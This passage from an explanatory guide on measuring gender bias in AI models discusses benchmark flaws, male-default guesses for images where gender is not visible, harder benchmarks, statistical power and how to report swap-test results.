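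Blodgett and colleagues counted the faults but didn't measure how they affected the scores. Faulty questions can hide bias as well as exaggerate it. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a text benchmark for Bangladesh, compared 372 question templates that human annotators had accepted with 94 that they had rejected. Every model showed more bias on the accepted templates, in both English and Bangla. GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English was 0.475 on the accepted templates and 0.179 on the rejected ones. The two groups covered different mixes of topics, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a low bias score is weak evidence that a model is unbiased if many of the questions are faulty.

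Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, identified a problem with tests that state a person's group in words. They inserted racial labels into sentences such as "A cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" and had language models rate each sentence's sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. Many models wrongly rated sentences about white people as negative more often than they did for all groups on average.

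Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the cause is markedness, the habit of mentioning a trait only when it departs from an assumed default. People write "CEO" for a man and "female CEO" for a woman, so "a white cartoonist" is an unusual phrase and may cause the model to make errors. Sentences that labelled people as male produced a similar pattern, though it was less often significant. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is unproven, since confirming it would probably require training a model from scratch on text that labels every group equally often. Another possibility is that "white" as a racial label appears mostly in discussions of racism, so models associate the word with negative text. Under either explanation, the errors are real, but they are weak evidence of how the models treat white people whose race is not mentioned.

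Pictures largely avoid this problem because a photo can show a man without calling him "male", but the wording of the question can bring it back. For example, GenderBias-VL's combined test uses the odd phrase "the male's occupation", so "the person's occupation" is safer.

A good swap test can show whether a visible change of gender affects a model's answer to a particular question, in which direction and by roughly how much. It can't show where the model learned the difference, or how the model treats people whose gender isn't visible.

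### When the picture doesn't show the person's gender

Marin-Llobet and colleagues studied such people in May 2026. The faceless hairdressers came from their set of over 800 pictures of people in 15 occupations, generated with Gemini 2.5 Flash. One person discarded any pictures that showed visible signs of gender. The table shows the percentage of the time that the four open models guessed "male" for eight of the other occupations.

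| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7% | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Scientist | 49% | 88 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Nurse | 87% | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72 | 72 | 97 | 83 |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40 | 47 | 73 | 53 |
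| Makeup artist | 98% | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

A model that guessed from employment statistics would have answered "female" for the last five occupations. Makeup artist was the only occupation for which all four models guessed mostly "female", and no model guessed mostly "female" for any male-dominated occupation. When Qwen2-VL was prompted to explain its reasoning about a florist, it wrote that flower shops are typically associated with women and that the job isn't gender-specific, then guessed "male".

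The researchers also looked inside the models. For each image patch, they took the model's internal representation in every layer and found the 20 closest matches in a balanced list of male and female words. The patch's score is

$$\frac{\text{female words} - \text{male words}}{20}$$

so 14 female and 6 male words give +0.4. The score for the whole picture is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest associations.

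For firefighters and construction workers, the patches leaned male from the early layers to the last. For nurses and makeup artists, they leaned female throughout, though less strongly towards the end. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, they leaned female in the middle layers, but this association collapsed in the late layers, where most of the guesses were "male". No occupation showed the reverse pattern. The collapse also appeared, more weakly, in a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning therefore probably strengthened the pattern rather than creating it.

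Marin-Llobet and colleagues altered these associations to test whether they affect the guesses. Removing the gender association from the patches in a middle layer of Qwen2-VL reduced "female" guesses for nurses from 65% to 30%. Adding a female association in the middle layers raised "female" guesses from about 22% to 100% across three occupations, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect.

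The evidence for the male guesses is stronger than the evidence for their explanation. The removal experiment used only 20 pictures per occupation. "Female" guesses fell from 13 to 6 for nurses, but only from 10 to 8 for librarians. They couldn't fall for firefighters because there were none to begin with. The experiment that added a female association is more convincing because it had a random control. It shows that the middle layers matter, but not that the late collapse causes the male guesses.

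Adding the female association in the late layers didn't change the guesses. By that stage the model may already have extracted the information it uses from the patches, in which case the collapse could be a side effect. This result isn't conclusive either, because the added change was small relative to the numbers in those layers.

The pictures are another weak point. A faceless figure can still have broad shoulders or short hair, so the researchers should have asked several people to guess the gender too. If those people also guessed "male", the pictures weren't ambiguous. The researchers compared the generated pictures with real photographs, but only for construction workers and nurses, with ten pictures per condition. All four models are also small, so larger ones may behave differently.

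### Why a clear swap would miss the male default

When the picture shows a person's gender clearly, the visible evidence can outweigh a model's default. Suppose the default adds 2 to the log-odds of "male", while a clearly male face adds 6 and a clearly female face subtracts 6:

| Picture | Log-odds of "male" | Probability of "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly a man | 8 | 99.97% |
| Clearly a woman | −4 | 1.8% |
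| Gender not visible | 2 | 88% |

The model identifies both the man and the woman correctly nearly every time, so a swap test would find almost nothing. The default appears only in the third row.

When a picture doesn't make a person's gender clear, whether the model's guess matters depends on the product. A model that can write "the person" may never need to guess, but one that writes captions in Spanish often has to choose between a masculine and a feminine word for the person's job. If users are likely to submit pictures of people in protective gear or seen from behind, the tester should include such pictures and report their results separately from those of the swap.

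### When recent models get almost everything right

Recent models do so well on older bias benchmarks that a swap test built from similar questions may find almost no errors to compare. *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a harder benchmark, which pairs questions from BBQ, an older text benchmark, with generated pictures. Each question asks for a judgment that the picture can't support, so the only correct answer is a version of "cannot determine".

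One language model wrote new questions and learned to favour those that drew unsupported answers from five open models. A second language model then rewrote the questions over three rounds, using the models' replies. For example, a question about whether a person has difficulty learning new technology became one about whether a volunteer would expect that person to need more help than others. The benchmark, DeepBiasBench, combines questions from all stages.

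The table shows the percentage of correct answers on gender for five models. SB-Bench and VLBiasBench are earlier picture benchmarks that also derive from BBQ.

| Model | Starting questions | SB-Bench | VLBiasBench | DeepBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 95.9 | 98.8 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.6 | 97.4 | 99.9 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.2 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.2 | 95.3 | 75.1 | 86.8 |
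| InternVL3-8B | 98.8 | 85.5 | 97.6 | 71.2 |

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% on the starting questions and 93.6% on DeepBiasBench, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% and 76.2%. A perfect score on the easier questions evidently didn't mean a model would avoid unsupported judgments on harder ones.

Li and colleagues mark each picture separately, so these scores don't measure the effect of a gender swap. If a model answers "yes" for both the man and the woman, it gets two errors, even though it treated them alike. Comparing the answers for the two pictures would show whether gender made a difference. Some of the rewritten questions also ask what another person would expect, which is the same flaw as in REFLECT's forced-choice prompt. In addition, 3.4% of the gender questions in a sample of 500 failed a manual check. Claude Opus 4.7 got 6.4% of its answers wrong, so faulty questions could account for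 about half of its errors in the worst case.

McNemar's test has little power when accuracy is near perfect, because it uses only discordant pairs, in which the model gets one image right and the other wrong. If a model is 98.8% accurate on 200 image pairs, about 5 of its 400 answers are wrong, so there can be at most about 5 discordant pairs. Even if all five favoured the man, the exact p-value would be 0.06, so no result could be significant at the 0.05 level. With 2% of pairs discordant, detecting a gap of 1 percentage point would take about 1,570 pairs.

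Such a result is still informative, because so few errors leave little room for a large gap on these questions. To learn more, the tester needs harder questions, or the model's probabilities if they are available. It is best to pick questions by their overall error rate in a trial run and then use new pictures for the main test. Picking the questions with the largest gender gaps would also select gaps that arose by chance.

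A near-zero bias score can also be misleading for the successors to the models in the table. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) had models rate places on traits such as the intelligence of their inhabitants, on a scale from 0 to 9.9. GPT-6 Luna's bias score was close to zero because it rated nearly every place about 5. Yet under most wordings of the question, it tended to give lower intelligence ratings to places with higher infant mortality. When the prompt identified places by their coordinates, reversing the scale raised the model's refusals on intelligence from 10% to 61%. The study was about geography, but a gender test that uses ratings could have the same problem, so the tester should report the spread of the ratings and the number of refusals along with the average gap.

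### A reporting template

A reader should be able to check the claim against the evidence without asking the tester for more data. The example below gives the details for the invented test with the tools.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and dates | Exact version, settings and dates of all runs |
| Task | Which of two tools is the person holding? Both option orders, same wording for both versions |
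| Image source | Real workplace photos, with both versions edited by the same image editor |
| Source photos | 260 at the start, 200 in the final analysis, one pair from each |
| Rejected pairs | 56 of 260: 31 from photos of men and 25 from photos of women |
| Refusals | 4 of the remaining 204 pairs: 3 only for the woman, 1 only for the man. Whatever the missing answers, the gap stays between about 9 and 13 points |
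| Accuracy | 86% for men, 75% for women |
| Errors in both directions | Wrong only for the woman: 27 pairs. Wrong only for the man: 5 pairs |
| Control edit | A different man in place of each man: 16 right answers became wrong and 14 wrong answers became right |
| Gap and 95% interval | 11 points in favour of men, from 6 to 16 |
| Claim | "The model identified tools in these workplace photos less accurately when the person looked like a woman" |
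| Not tested | Other tasks, people whose gender isn't visible, and effects on users |

If the pairs share source photos, the interval has to account for that. If the tester tried several tasks or models, the report should list all of them, including those that showed no difference.

The wording of the claim should depend on the result. In the earlier example, where the gap was 4 points and the interval ran from −2 to +10, the tester could write, "We did not establish a difference, and a gap of up to 10 points in favour of men remains possible." To call the gap small, the tester would need to decide in advance how large a gap still counts as small, then run an equivalence test against that limit.
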